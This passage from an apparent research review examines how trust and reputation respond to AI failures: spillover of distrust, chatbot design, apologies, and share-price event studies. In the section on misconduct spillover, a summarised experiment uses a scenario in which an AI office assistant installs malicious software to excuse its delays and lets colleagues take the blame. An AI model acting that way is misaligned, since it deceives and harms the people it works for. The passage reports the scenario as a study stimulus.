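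Some people generalised more than others. In a study of 400 people, the difference in how much participants generalised from an algorithm's failure and from a person's was reliable only among those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point measure of discomfort with new technology. The average score was 3.41.

All these participants read about failures. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, tested whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people avoid unrelated ones. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks, and poor performance by one lowered their willingness to use the others. The proposed reason is that a bad experience lowers people's confidence in what they and AI can achieve together. If so, a failure could put someone off systems that do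 not resemble the one that failed.

### Misconduct and moral spillover

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied deliberate wrongdoing instead of error. Their first experiment, with 720 people, involved an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant installs malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues get scolded for the delays. In a neutral version, the assistant installs ordinary software by the standard procedure. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants (or human assistants) in general were to behave immorally, for instance by doing something illegal against orders.

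The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans.

| Experiment | Group that participants rated | After neutral conduct | After sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| 1 | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| 2 | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

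The neutral version provides the baseline that Longoni and colleagues' studies lack, so these rises are spillover. In the first experiment, the rise was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). In the second, one AI's sabotage made people think worse of all AIs, while one human's sabotage barely changed their opinion of humanity. People also thought AIs in general deserved less moral concern after the sabotage (3.65, down from 4.28).

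Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. A simpler explanation is that participants knew of far more people than AIs, so one more dishonest human assistant would barely change their view of humans. They already thought humans in general quite capable of immoral acts, and even after the sabotage they rated AIs as less capable of them than humans. The second experiment also made three changes at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. Participants now met a named assistant, judged a broader group and rated both AIs and humans.

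The first experiment is more relevant to a firm choosing between chatbots and call-centre workers, because it compares two kinds of assistant. In that experiment, the human's misconduct also hurt the reputation of other human assistants. It is doubtful how far these findings apply to an honest mistake about a refund.

### Named firms

None of these experiments used named AI companies, so the evidence about real firms is looser. Longoni and colleagues mention Best Buy, which hired a company whose algorithm scored shoppers' behaviour and wrongly barred many of them from returning goods. The resulting class action also named other companies that had automated their refund policies. In *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, Wang and Laufer (2025) collect more cases of what they call guilt by association. After *Sports Illustrated* was found to have published AI-written articles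 under invented authors, BuzzFeed and other media companies that used AI also faced scrutiny. After a Cruise robotaxi injured a pedestrian, a case De Freitas also uses, people became warier of self-driving cars in general.

According to Wang and Laufer, a crisis spreads to an innocent firm when people easily connect it with the guilty one, for example because both are airlines or both advertise themselves as driven by AI, and when the crisis looks like a symptom of a wider problem. They advise innocent firms to stress how their technology differs. This fits the study in which a note about varied systems removed most of the gap, but that note came from the study materials, and customers may be less likely to believe a company defending itself. The cases show that critics widened their attention to other firms, but not how much business or trust those firms lost.

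Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands in the United States lost net trust over the year. xAI fell furthest, by 5.5 points, while Google's Gemini gained six. Spillover from one brand's failure could explain the shared decline, but so could general worry about jobs or misinformation, and Gemini's rise shows that trust in one brand can grow while trust in most others falls. The survey does not connect any of these changes to a particular failure.

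### A shared reputation

Economists had a theory of this effect long before today's chatbots. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, treats a group's reputation as made up of its members' reputations. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge a member by the group's past behavior. They could ignore the group if they saw each record in full, but if they saw nothing of individual records, no member would gain by behaving well.

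The 1993 working paper, Tirole (1993), applies this to corruption. Someone who hires an agent can offer an important task or a minor one. The important task pays more if the agent is honest (H rather than h) and less if the agent cheats (D rather than d), with H > h > d > D. If p is the probability that the agent will be honest, the important task is the better offer when

pH + (1 − p)D > ph + (1 − p)d, or p > (d − D) ÷ [(H − h) + (d − D)].

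The same reasoning applies to a customer who can let a firm's AI agent rebook a flight or use it only to look up departure times. With invented payoffs of H = 10, h = 4, d = 2 and D = −10, the customer should allow the rebooking only if the probability that the firm is careful is above 12 ÷ 18, or about 67%.

Now suppose that 70% of firms are careful, and that a careless firm's past failures come to the customer's notice 30% of the time. A firm with no known failures is then careful with probability

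0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 77%,

and the customer trusts it. If only half of firms are careful, the figure drops to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 59%. The customer now refuses to let any agent rebook, including that of a careful firm with a spotless record. If failures came to light 60% of the time instead, the same spotless record would be worth 71%, and the customer would trust the firm again. A careful firm can therefore gain when its rivals' failures become public, provided that customers can tell whose failures they were.

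Distrust can also reinforce itself, because firms have less reason to keep a clean record when it no longer earns them trust. In Tirole's model, a single period of widespread corruption can leave a society permanently corrupt, because newcomers inherit the suspicion their elders earned and are not rewarded for honesty. A single honest period does not undo the damage. Tirole presents this asymmetry as an example, not a general law.

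He also applies the theory within firms. A car buyer does not know which worker fitted the brakes, but the manufacturer can find out and protect its brand by dismissing a careless worker. An industry is less able to protect its reputation, because airlines that use chatbots carefully cannot remove a careless airline from the industry.

### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

The best market evidence of a shared reputation comes from cars. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated the effect on the other German carmakers, which were not part of the scandal. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group after an event with the change over the same period in a group that the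 event should not have affected. They combined it with a model of demand, which infers how much people value each car from what they buy.

After the Volkswagen scandal, buyers' valuation of the other German makers' vehicles fell by $2,057 on average, and their annual sales fell by 34.6%. The damage to the German makers' shared reputation was evidently large, since it outweighed any sales they gained from people who bought, say, a BMW instead of a Volkswagen.

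The Volkswagen case is an imperfect analogy for AI failures because the company committed deliberate fraud, which is closer to Ezal's sabotage than to a chatbot's mistake, and because the link between the firms was nationality. A shared technology might link firms more strongly in people's minds, since they could suspect the same fault in all of them, or more weakly, since few customers choose an airline for its chatbot.

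### Who bears the loss

Suppose a failure costs the industry 10, of which the firm at fault bears 2 and its rivals bear 8. A safety measure would cut the chance of that failure by ten percentage points. The measure is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the industry but only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the firm, which counts only its own loss. If the measure costs 0.5, the firm will not buy it.

With five equal firms, each loses 2 from every failure, whichever firm causes it. If all five bought the measure, each would pay 0.5 and save 5 × 0.2 = 1, because each purchase saves every firm 0.2. But each firm does better still if only the other four pay, so none buys the measure unless something binds them all to do so.

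Suppose instead that customers keep trusting chatbots but switch to the firm's rivals. The firm at fault loses 10, the rivals gain 8, and the industry loses only 2.

| | Firm at fault loses | Rivals lose | Industry loses | Measure's worth to the firm | Measure's worth to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared distrust | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Switching to rivals | 10 | −8 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

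The firm now buys the measure at 0.5, although the industry as a whole would be better off without it. The purchase may still be worthwhile for society, because the industry's loss leaves out harm to customers and bystanders. That harm is part of the wider question of whether losing customers is enough to make firms pay for safety.

A real failure probably lowers trust in rival firms and also sends some customers to them. If rivals lose 8 from distrust and gain 4 from switching, while the firm at fault loses 6, the industry loses 10 in total. The firm at fault then counts only six tenths of the industry's loss when it decides how much to invest in safety.

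The laboratory findings suggest that distrust after an AI failure tends to spread to other AI systems. In Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's experiments, people judged a brand less harshly after an ordinary algorithm's error than after an employee's. In Longoni and colleagues' experiments, an algorithm's error made people more suspicious of other algorithms than an employee's error made them of other employees. If both results held in a real market, replacing staff with software would reduce the harm an error does to the firm that made it and increase the harm to other firms. But this inference combines results from different scenarios, one about companies and one about public agencies, and neither set of experiments recorded where customers went. A customer who distrusts every chatbot may telephone the same airline, so airlines would lose some of the savings they hoped for from automation but no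 fares. Or the customer may switch to an airline that still answers the phone with people, so rivals with call centres would gain business at the expense of those with chatbots.

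## How firms present their AI and answer for its errors

A firm has little control over what customers think of AI in general, but it decides whether its chatbot has a name and a face, what to promise about it and what to say after a mistake. When researchers varied these choices but kept the failure the same, people's opinions of the firm changed.

### A bot called Jamie

Many firms give their chatbots human names and faces. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, suspected that this would backfire with customers who were already angry. They first studied a mobile phone company's chatbot, a cartoon young woman with a name and a page listing her likes and dislikes. In one European country, customers held 461,689 chats with it in a year and rated 34,639 of them, at an average of 2.16 stars out of five. Everyone met the same bot, so the researchers took a customer's use of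 its name as a sign of treating it like a person, and measured anger by counting angry words. Customers who used the bot's name were less satisfied than those who didn't, but only if they also used angry words.

This evidence comes from real customers, but it is weak. Customers used the bot's name only about three times per hundred chats, the result only just reached significance (p = 0.05), and angry customers who typed the name may simply have been angrier than those who didn't.

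The four experiments that followed give better evidence. In one, participants imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. Some read a version meant to anger them, in which the delivery was late and phone representatives passed them from one to another. All participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and wrote in the first person. Both bots followed the same script and left the delivery problem for a human representative. The table gives the average scores when the bot had not resolved the problem.

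| Customer's mood and what they rated | Plain bot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Angry: satisfaction with the chat (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral: satisfaction with the chat (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Sad: satisfaction with the chat (1 to 5) | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| Angry: opinion of the company (1 to 7) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Angry: intention to buy (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |

The difference for neutral customers could have been due to chance, and the sad customers preferred Jamie. Moffatt was bereaved at the time of the first chat and had reason to be angry months later, so the same passenger might have liked a human-like bot in November and resented it in February. Even with the name and face, participants could tell they were talking to a machine. On a scale from person to machine, they rated every version close to the machine end.

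Crolic and colleagues think the problem comes from customers' expectations. Before the chat, participants expected more of Jamie than of the plain bot (5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale), but afterwards they rated the two about equally. The researchers think angry customers punish this disappointment, while calm customers overlook it. The evidence for higher expectations is strong, but the evidence for this difference between angry and calm customers is not, because the estimated role of expectations did not differ significantly between the two groups. There may be other reasons too. According to the Criminal Law Library Blog's summary of 2026 research at Drexel University, people may react to an expressive humanoid robot's mistake more as a social offence than as a technical fault.

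When the bot solved the problem, its design no longer affected ratings, and angry customers gave the company 5.36 on average. When Jamie, the bot with a name and face, left them without an answer, they gave it 4.28. Removing the name and face raised that to 5.06, about 70% of the gain from solving the problem. However, participants gave these ratings minutes after a chat about an imaginary camera, and a real customer would still have to find out whether the camera would arrive in time.

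### Promising less

If high expectations cause the damage, a firm can try to lower them. In the last of these experiments, 302 people read the angry scenario, and some also read a notice saying the bot would do its best, but "please don't get your hopes too high". With the notice, expectations of Jamie fell from 5.34 to 3.73, about the level for the plain bot, and the penalty for the human-like design disappeared. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) recommends that firms present their chatbots modestly and gives the example of Slack's, which introduced itself as "just a bot, a simple bot".

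Overstating what the AI can do has the opposite effect. De Freitas reports that people blame a company more for an AI failure if it had exaggerated the system's abilities, citing Tesla's Autopilot as an example of the risk. By contrast, Renier and colleagues found that an algorithm's error seemed no worse to readers who had learned that it usually outperforms people, but nobody in their story had advertised the algorithm. A company that exaggerates has also misled its customers, who may be punishing the dishonesty as well as the failure.

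Extra blame may still not be enough to keep marketing honest. An exaggerated claim can help win every customer who hears it, but it hurts the firm only if the system fails and people remember the claim.

### Saying that it is a machine

Most of the evidence on disclosure concerns messages between individuals. *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI-written apologies, describes an experiment published this October in which 546 people, mainly Chinese students, played an instructor receiving a student's apology. The clearer the signs that AI had helped write the apology, the less sincere they found it. Participants who had first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious even of a later message without such signs.

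People who don't disclose their use of AI avoid this penalty as long as nobody finds out. In another experiment that Lee describes, recipients who heard nothing about AI hardly suspected it. But across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, trust in people who used AI fell furthest when someone else revealed it. If customers react to firms in the same way, a firm that sends an AI-written apology does best if nobody finds out, worse if it discloses this, and worst if a journalist reports it.

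### Apologies from the machine

The most direct comparison of human and AI apologies is a 2026 paper in the journal *AI and Society*. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, describes the paper's two experiments. Participants estimated weights (an objective task) or scored attractiveness (a subjective one) with advice from either an AI or a human expert. After some accurate advice, the adviser made a large error, then said nothing, made a simple apology, or apologised and gave a cause. The cause was either internal (the tool could not yet handle certain features of an image) or external (the information fed into the AI had not included similar images).

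The researchers measured reliance by the weight participants gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

The weight people give to advice is how far they move from their first estimate toward it, so someone who guesses 60 kilograms, is advised 80 and settles on 70 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. After an error and an apology, the weight fell by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human expert. A simple apology from the AI did not restore reliance. Attributing the error to an external cause restored more reliance than attributing it to an internal one, but only in the objective task, where it helped the AI more than the human.

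The result makes sense if people believe that machines do not learn. They would then expect an AI that admits a limitation to repeat its error, whereas missing information sounds like something that can be added. But somebody at the developer or the deployer chose the information, and a customer who accepts the excuse may go back to the chatbot but think worse of the airline. The experiments measured reliance on the adviser and confidence in its advice, so they don't show which effect is larger.

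*Owning Mistakes Sincerely* found nearly the reverse in a study of 37 people. AI agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. The sample is very small, and people may like an agent that owns up without wanting to follow its advice.

Explaining the error looks like a safer choice than either. In an experiment with 261 people that TU Dortmund reported this year, human-like responses and explanations restored trust about equally after a conversational agent failed, but more people kept using the agent after an explanation. The 162 participants in *Who's Sorry Now* also generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but they favoured apologies that expressed empathy when the chatbot's answer had been biased.

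Research on robots gives less reason to expect apologies or other verbal responses to restore trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it did not and one in which it made things worse. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. None of the robot's apologies, denials, explanations or promises fully restored trust. This matters for chatbots because they can repeat the same wrong answer and apology to the same customer.

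*Beyond Bullshit* argues that a chatbot cannot apologise, since it only echoes what people say and is not the kind of agent that can take responsibility. *Who's Sorry Now* lists the philosopher Nick Smith's conditions for a full apology, one of which is that whoever apologises must have the standing to accept the blame. For a false refund rule, the airline would have that standing. In these experiments the adviser itself apologised, so they don't show how much more an apology from the firm would achieve.

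### Blaming the customer

Some firms respond to an AI failure by denying responsibility and saying that the public misused the AI. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) call this mirroring and tested it in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*. They gave 586 Americans a news story about an invented airline whose chatbot had failed. The story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or consumers. Participants then read the airline's response, which always blamed consumers but expressed empathy with them in only half of the cases.

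| News story blamed | Airline's reputation after a denial with empathy (1 to 7) | After a denial without empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4.28 | 3.96 |
| The airline, chatbot or developer | 4.29 | 3.46 |

When the airline showed empathy, its reputation was the same whoever the newspaper had blamed. When it didn't, contradicting the newspaper lowered its reputation by another half point. (These figures follow the paper's results and conclusion, which group the stories differently from its description of the design.)

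Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that an empathetic denial can significantly reduce the damage to a firm's reputation, but their experiment shows only that it does better than a cold denial. Every participant read a denial, so we can't tell whether the airline would have done better by apologising or saying nothing. It is also doubtful whether the result would hold for someone in Moffatt's position. Participants read about other people's trouble and could not check the airline's story, whereas a passenger who had asked an ordinary question about a refund would know the accusation was false.

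### Promising to supervise it

Firms also promise closer supervision. After an algorithm's error led to anti-Semitic advertisements on Facebook in 2017, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised "more human review and oversight". Srinivasan and Abi tested such promises in their second experiment on the Fiat Chrysler recall, with 368 participants. The table gives the average brand attitude for each combination of culprit and promise.

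| Who erred | Brand attitude after a promise of technological supervision | After a promise of managerial supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.71 | 4.13 |
| Employees | 4.15 | 4.63 |

People seem to want a remedy that matches whoever or whatever made the error. The promises hardly changed participants' expectations. Those who read about managers expected only about a third of a point more human supervision than the others, but attitudes toward the brand changed by about half a point.

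The experiment had no group without an announcement, so it cannot show whether the matching promise helped or the mismatched one hurt. The same researchers' earlier experiment on the recall allows a rough comparison. With no promise, brand attitude was 4.59 after the algorithm's error and 4.17 after the employees' error. Compared with those scores, promising technological supervision made almost no difference in either case. Promising managerial supervision raised the score by about half a point when employees had erred and lowered it by about as much when the algorithm had. The two experiments had different participants, so this comparison is only suggestive.

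Srinivasan and Abi advise firms not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error, although they add that it "may actually be effective in fixing the algorithm". If both claims are right, a firm could harm its reputation by announcing a measure that works. It could adopt the measure without announcing it, but would then gain only from the errors prevented. Longoni and colleagues found that people expected fewer errors from an algorithm when a person made the final decision, but the researchers were describing how a different system already worked, not a measure promised after a failure.

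### When wording is cheaper than prevention

A firm can reduce its losses by making fewer errors or by losing less on each one, but doing either reduces the savings from the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers notice 500 errors a year and each costs the firm $100 in lost custom, or $50,000 in total. Better testing would halve the errors for $20,000 and save $25,000, so it is worth buying. New wording would cut the loss per error by 30% for $1,000, saving $15,000. If the firm changes the wording first, its annual loss falls to $35,000 and testing would save only $17,500, so the firm no longer buys it. As a result, 250 more customers a year get a wrong answer than if it had bought the testing.

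In general, the value of prevention to the firm is

errors prevented × loss per error,

so whatever lowers the loss per error makes prevention worth less by the same proportion. Customers' own losses do not enter the calculation. The experiments suggest that the wording could matter this much, at least for opinions: one sentence of empathy, a different promise or the removal of a cartoon face each moved ratings by between a third and four fifths of a point.

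Misleading wording carries a risk that honest wording does not, because the truth may come out. If exposure tripled the loss per error to $300, the wording in the example would pay as long as

$70 × (1 − q) + $300 × q < $100,

where q is the chance of exposure. That holds when q is below 13%. Lee's article supports the idea that exposure makes things much worse, and Cruise's trouble with regulators over its incomplete account of the 2023 crash points the same way. But neither shows how often firms get caught. Screenshots like Moffatt's may make it more likely. The evidence that denial backfires even when nobody exposes it is weaker. A cold denial did worse than a kind one, and 37 people preferred agents that accepted the blame, but in the *AI and Society* paper pointing to an outside cause worked better for the AI than accepting it.

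Some wording also reduces harm. A customer who is told that the chatbot is only a bot may check its answer before buying a ticket, and an explanation of an error can show people which answers not to trust. Presenting AI as an employee can increase harm. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers, who spotted 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented this way. They also held individuals less accountable for errors, by nine percentage points, and held the AI more accountable, by eight points. A firm that calls its chatbot a colleague may therefore let more mistakes reach customers, and if the chatbot also has a name and a face, angry customers are likely to judge those mistakes more harshly.

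## What share prices show after AI incidents

Survey ratings show what people think of a firm after a failure, but not what the failure costs it. For publicly traded companies, share prices offer an estimate. A share's price roughly reflects the earnings investors expect, so it usually falls within a day or two if a failure makes them expect fewer customers or larger fines. Share prices also move every day for unrelated reasons, so researchers use an event study, the standard method for isolating the effect of one piece of news.

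### How an event study works

Researchers first estimate how the share would have moved without the news. They take a period of ordinary trading, the estimation window, and fit a line that relates the share's daily return (its percentage change in price) to the market's:

expected return = a + b × market return.

The slope b shows how strongly the share follows the market, and a is its average daily drift. In a study of fines, Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, estimated both from trading between 250 and 50 days before each event, which kept early leaks of the news out of the estimate. The abnormal return (AR) is the part of the actual return R that the line does not predict:

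AR = R − (a + b × market return).

Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over an event window to get the cumulative abnormal return. The window often runs from the day before the news to the day after, because news can leak early and some investors react late. In an invented example, a is 0.02%, b is 1.2, and on day 0 a newspaper reports that a firm's AI agent has been overcharging customers.

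| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50% | 0.62% | 0.40% | −0.22% |
| 0 | −0.40% | −0.46% | −1.70% | −1.24% |
| +1 | 0.30% | 0.38% | 0.34% | −0.04% |
| Sum | | 0.54% | −0.96% | −1.50% |

The share price fell by about 1%, but without the news it should have risen by 0.5%, so the estimated effect is −1.5%.

The last step is to test whether chance could have produced a fall of this size. If the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% on ordinary days, the standard deviation of their sum over three days is 2% × √3 = 3.5%. Dividing the fall by this figure gives a t-value of −0.4, and researchers usually call a result significant only if its t-value is beyond about ±2. The test can therefore detect only a very large loss in a single share. In Méndez-Suárez and colleagues' data, the parent company of Ticketmaster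 had an abnormal return of −20% in the 11 days around a fine in 2020, and even this was not significant (t = −1.18) because its shares were so volatile that year.

Averaging over many firms reduces the noise because their random price movements partly cancel out. With 120 similar events, the standard error of the average is 3.5% ÷ √120 = 0.32%, so an average fall of 1.5% has a t-value of about −4.7.

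Even so, the method cannot detect the effect of ordinary errors. Suppose an airline worth $5 billion lost a thousand customers because of publicity like Moffatt's, and each would have brought in $1,000 of profit. The $1 million loss is 0.02% of the airline's value, far less than its shares move on a quiet day.

### From a price fall to a reputational penalty

A fall in value is not yet a measure of lost reputation. If the firm in the example is worth $10 billion, an abnormal fall of 1.5% is a loss of $150 million. Some of that is the money investors expect the firm to pay in fines, damages and repairs. If they expect $90 million of such costs, then

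reputational penalty = $150 million − $90 million = $60 million.

The $60 million is what investors expect the firm to lose because customers, partners or lenders think worse of it. This loss should be larger when the people harmed are customers, who can leave, than when they are strangers.

The penalty is calculated by subtracting legal and repair costs from the fall in market value, so an error in either figure changes the penalty. Suppose the 1.5% is an average over 120 such firms with the standard error above. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is then 0.9% to 2.1%, or $88 million to $212 million, and the interval for the penalty is −$2 million to $122 million. Even 120 firms would not quite establish that there was any penalty. The $90 million is also uncertain, because it should be the costs investors expected at the time, and researchers can usually see only what the firm eventually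 paid. If investors had expected legal and repair costs of $150 million, those costs would account for the whole fall.

Share prices also react only to new information. If investors thought there was a one in four chance of such a failure, the price already reflected a quarter of the loss. A fall of $150 million would then mean a total loss of $150 million ÷ 0.75 = $200 million and a penalty of $110 million.

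After an AI incident, the remainder may include more than reputational loss, because a firm that has to withdraw its AI agent also loses the savings that investors expected from it.

### Studies of AI incidents

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), the largest event study of AI failures, examined 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures lowered the companies' value on average. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than earlier ones. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by those of safety, privacy and fairness. The abstract gives the direction and order of these effects but not their sizes, so it supports the claim that investors react but provides no percentage for the calculation above.

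The result for small firms may be mostly arithmetic. A $60 million penalty is 0.6% of a $10 billion firm's value and 6% of a $1 billion firm's, even if investors judge both failures alike. The ranking of failures makes sense if share prices fall because firms lose customers. Customers have good reason to leave a service that gives wrong answers, while the victims of an unfair algorithm are often people the firm turned away. But with 120 failures divided among four types, there are only about 30 of each. If returns vary as much after AI failures as after cyberattacks (a standard deviation of 3.8% over three days), the difference between two types would have to be about two percentage points to be statistically significant.

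In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report a much larger figure, an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04% across five American firms. With so few firms, a single one could account for most of that average. If one firm's shares lost 90% and the other four lost 3.8% each, the average would be −21.04%. The t-value would be only −1.2, while significance with five observations requires about ±2.8.

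Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than firms without. They treat this as part of the harm, but firms already in trouble may be more likely to have incidents, or to make the news when they do, and investors may have been selling their shares for other reasons. The study also estimated a loss of 0.13% over three days for the rest of the financial industry. That is in line with the spillover of distrust in the laboratory, but it is tiny compared with the industry's usual movements.

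Event studies also depend on knowing when investors heard the news, which incident records are not designed to show. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, dates each incident from the start of the harm if the records give it, and otherwise uses the database's date. In Moffatt, the harm began in November 2022, but the public learned of it from the tribunal's decision more than a year later. The study also counts later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident, although each may be news to investors. Linking incidents to firms is also hard, because the developer and the deployer may both be publicly traded. In one case, a database named hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system they had exploited.

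### Fines that seemed not to matter

Unlike the studies above, Méndez-Suárez and colleagues concluded that markets do not punish firms for unethical AI. They examined 31 fines of at least €450,000 under the European Union's data protection law, which they class as penalties for unethical AI, and found significant abnormal returns after only three, those against Google, Equifax and Amazon. They also concluded that firms consider such fines worth paying.

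The sample's connection with AI is loose, since any large data protection fine could qualify, and it includes British Airways and the clothing retailer H&M. One of the three significant results also appears to rest on a wrong date. The paper's table dates Amazon's €746 million fine to February 2022, but Luxembourg's regulator imposed it in July 2021. With 31 separate tests at the 5% level, one or two would be significant by chance.

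Their conclusion that nothing happened is no better supported, because they tested the firms one at a time. The 31 returns in their table average −2.1%, a slightly larger loss than the 1% to 2% they report as usual after corporate scandals. A simple test across the firms gives a t-value of about −1.7, just short of significance, so the data fit a moderate penalty about as well as no penalty. Fines also often come long after the failure, when investors have already reacted to the first reports.

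### The warning from cyberattacks

After more than twenty years of event studies, researchers still disagree about whether the average cyberattack lowers a firm's value. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues collected 167 incidents at 73 North American firms between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return over three days was between −0.74% and −0.89%, depending on the method, which is close to earlier findings. Most of these losses were statistically significant under the usual tests but lost that significance after two corrections.

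The first correction is for event-induced variance. The ordinary test compares a fall with the share's movements on quiet days. But shares swing more widely in both directions around big news, so an average fall is more likely to occur by chance than the test implies. The correction measures the spread of returns across firms on the event days instead.

The other correction deals with cross-correlation. If the firms' unexplained returns tend to move together, 100 incidents provide less information than 100 independent ones would. The corrected test divides the t-value by

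√(1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of firms and r is the average correlation between their unexplained returns. With 100 firms, a correlation of only 0.02 gives √2.98 = 1.7, which turns a t-value of −2.6 into −1.5.

The table shows how the corrections affected the results for the 126 incidents for which Maréchal and colleagues could calculate all the tests. The simpler benchmark compares each share's return only with its own average. The other also allows for market movements and for differences between small and large firms and between cheap and expensive ones.

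| Benchmark | Average loss | t-value, uncorrected | Corrected for correlation | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share's own average | 0.88% | −2.26 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| Three market factors | 0.84% | −2.58 | −2.10 | −1.23 |

The correction for correlation lowered confidence that the losses differ from zero but did not change their estimated size, so the study does not show that cyberattacks are harmless to shareholders. The correction may also be too severe, because it matters most when events happen on the same days, and these were spread over almost nine years. Maréchal and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.012. Using that figure to undo the correction would bring the t-value in the second row back to between −1.5 and −1.95, still just short of the threshold.

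The study did find significant losses of about 1.3% from data breaches. However, it tested 11 types of incident, and at the 10% level about one would be expected to look significant by chance.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, used a much larger sample of 776 incidents at American firms over the same years. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day of the news and −0.30% over three days, both statistically significant (t = −2.16 and −2.22). Over 11 days the average loss was slightly larger, at 0.39%, but no longer significant, because the noise in returns grew more than the loss did. Over 21 days the loss was only 0.19%.

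The reported three-day t-value of −2.22 equals the average return divided by its ordinary standard error (3.80% ÷ √776 = 0.14%). That standard error accounts for the spread of returns around the events but not for correlation among those returns. Because −2.22 is barely past the threshold for significance, even a slight correlation would make the result insignificant.

The most quoted number from this study is a loss of $309 million per firm on the day of the news, calculated by multiplying the average loss of 0.15% by the firms' average value of $206 billion. This method is valid only if large and small firms lose the same percentage. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion loses 1% and one worth $399 billion loses nothing. The average loss is 0.5% and the average value is $200 billion, so the method gives a loss of $1 billion per firm, but the actual average is $5 million. If large firms lose a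 smaller percentage after AI failures, as Song and colleagues found, a dollar figure calculated this way would be too high.

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In both, the average loss is below 1% and hard to distinguish from zero. If research covering 776 incidents cannot establish whether there is an average loss, 120 AI failures are unlikely to establish how large one is, and the result could depend heavily on the choice of test.

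Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also found that firms lost more after a first attack than after later ones, and more if they had been known for good data protection. This fits the comparison of the chatbot and the human agent, in which an error does the most damage to an adviser that people expected to be excellent. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues likewise found smaller losses at firms that had been fined repeatedly. If AI failures follow the same pattern, a firm's share price would fall less after repeated failures than after its first.

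### Bard and the telescope

The best-known fall in share prices after an AI error had little to do with safety. In February 2023 Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a sample answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. On the day Reuters pointed this out, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value. Its shares fell by as much as 9% during the day and, according to The National (2023), closed 7.68% lower. The headline of Bove's *A robot's $100 billion error* (2023) attributed the loss to the mistake.

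Coulter and Bensinger (2023), reporting for Reuters, attributed the fall to the error and to a company event that had failed to impress, both of which fed a worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Because the two pieces of news arrived on the same day, daily prices cannot separate their effects. The error itself had harmed no one, and correcting it would have cost almost nothing. The subtraction used above would therefore count nearly the whole $100 billion as a reputational penalty, when much of it probably reflected lower expectations of Google's future profits from search. Investors cared about Bard's slip because it was evidence of how good Bard was, and they would have learned little about the product if an employee had made the same slip on stage.

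Rivals' share prices can help distinguish the two kinds of news. If investors had concluded that chatbots in general were unreliable, Microsoft's shares should have fallen too, since the company was building one into its own search engine. According to iTnews Asia's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's Bard makes mistake in ad*, Microsoft's shares rose about 3% before losing some of the gain. This fits a loss of competitiveness at Alphabet better than a loss of trust in chatbots, though one day's movement in one share is weak evidence.

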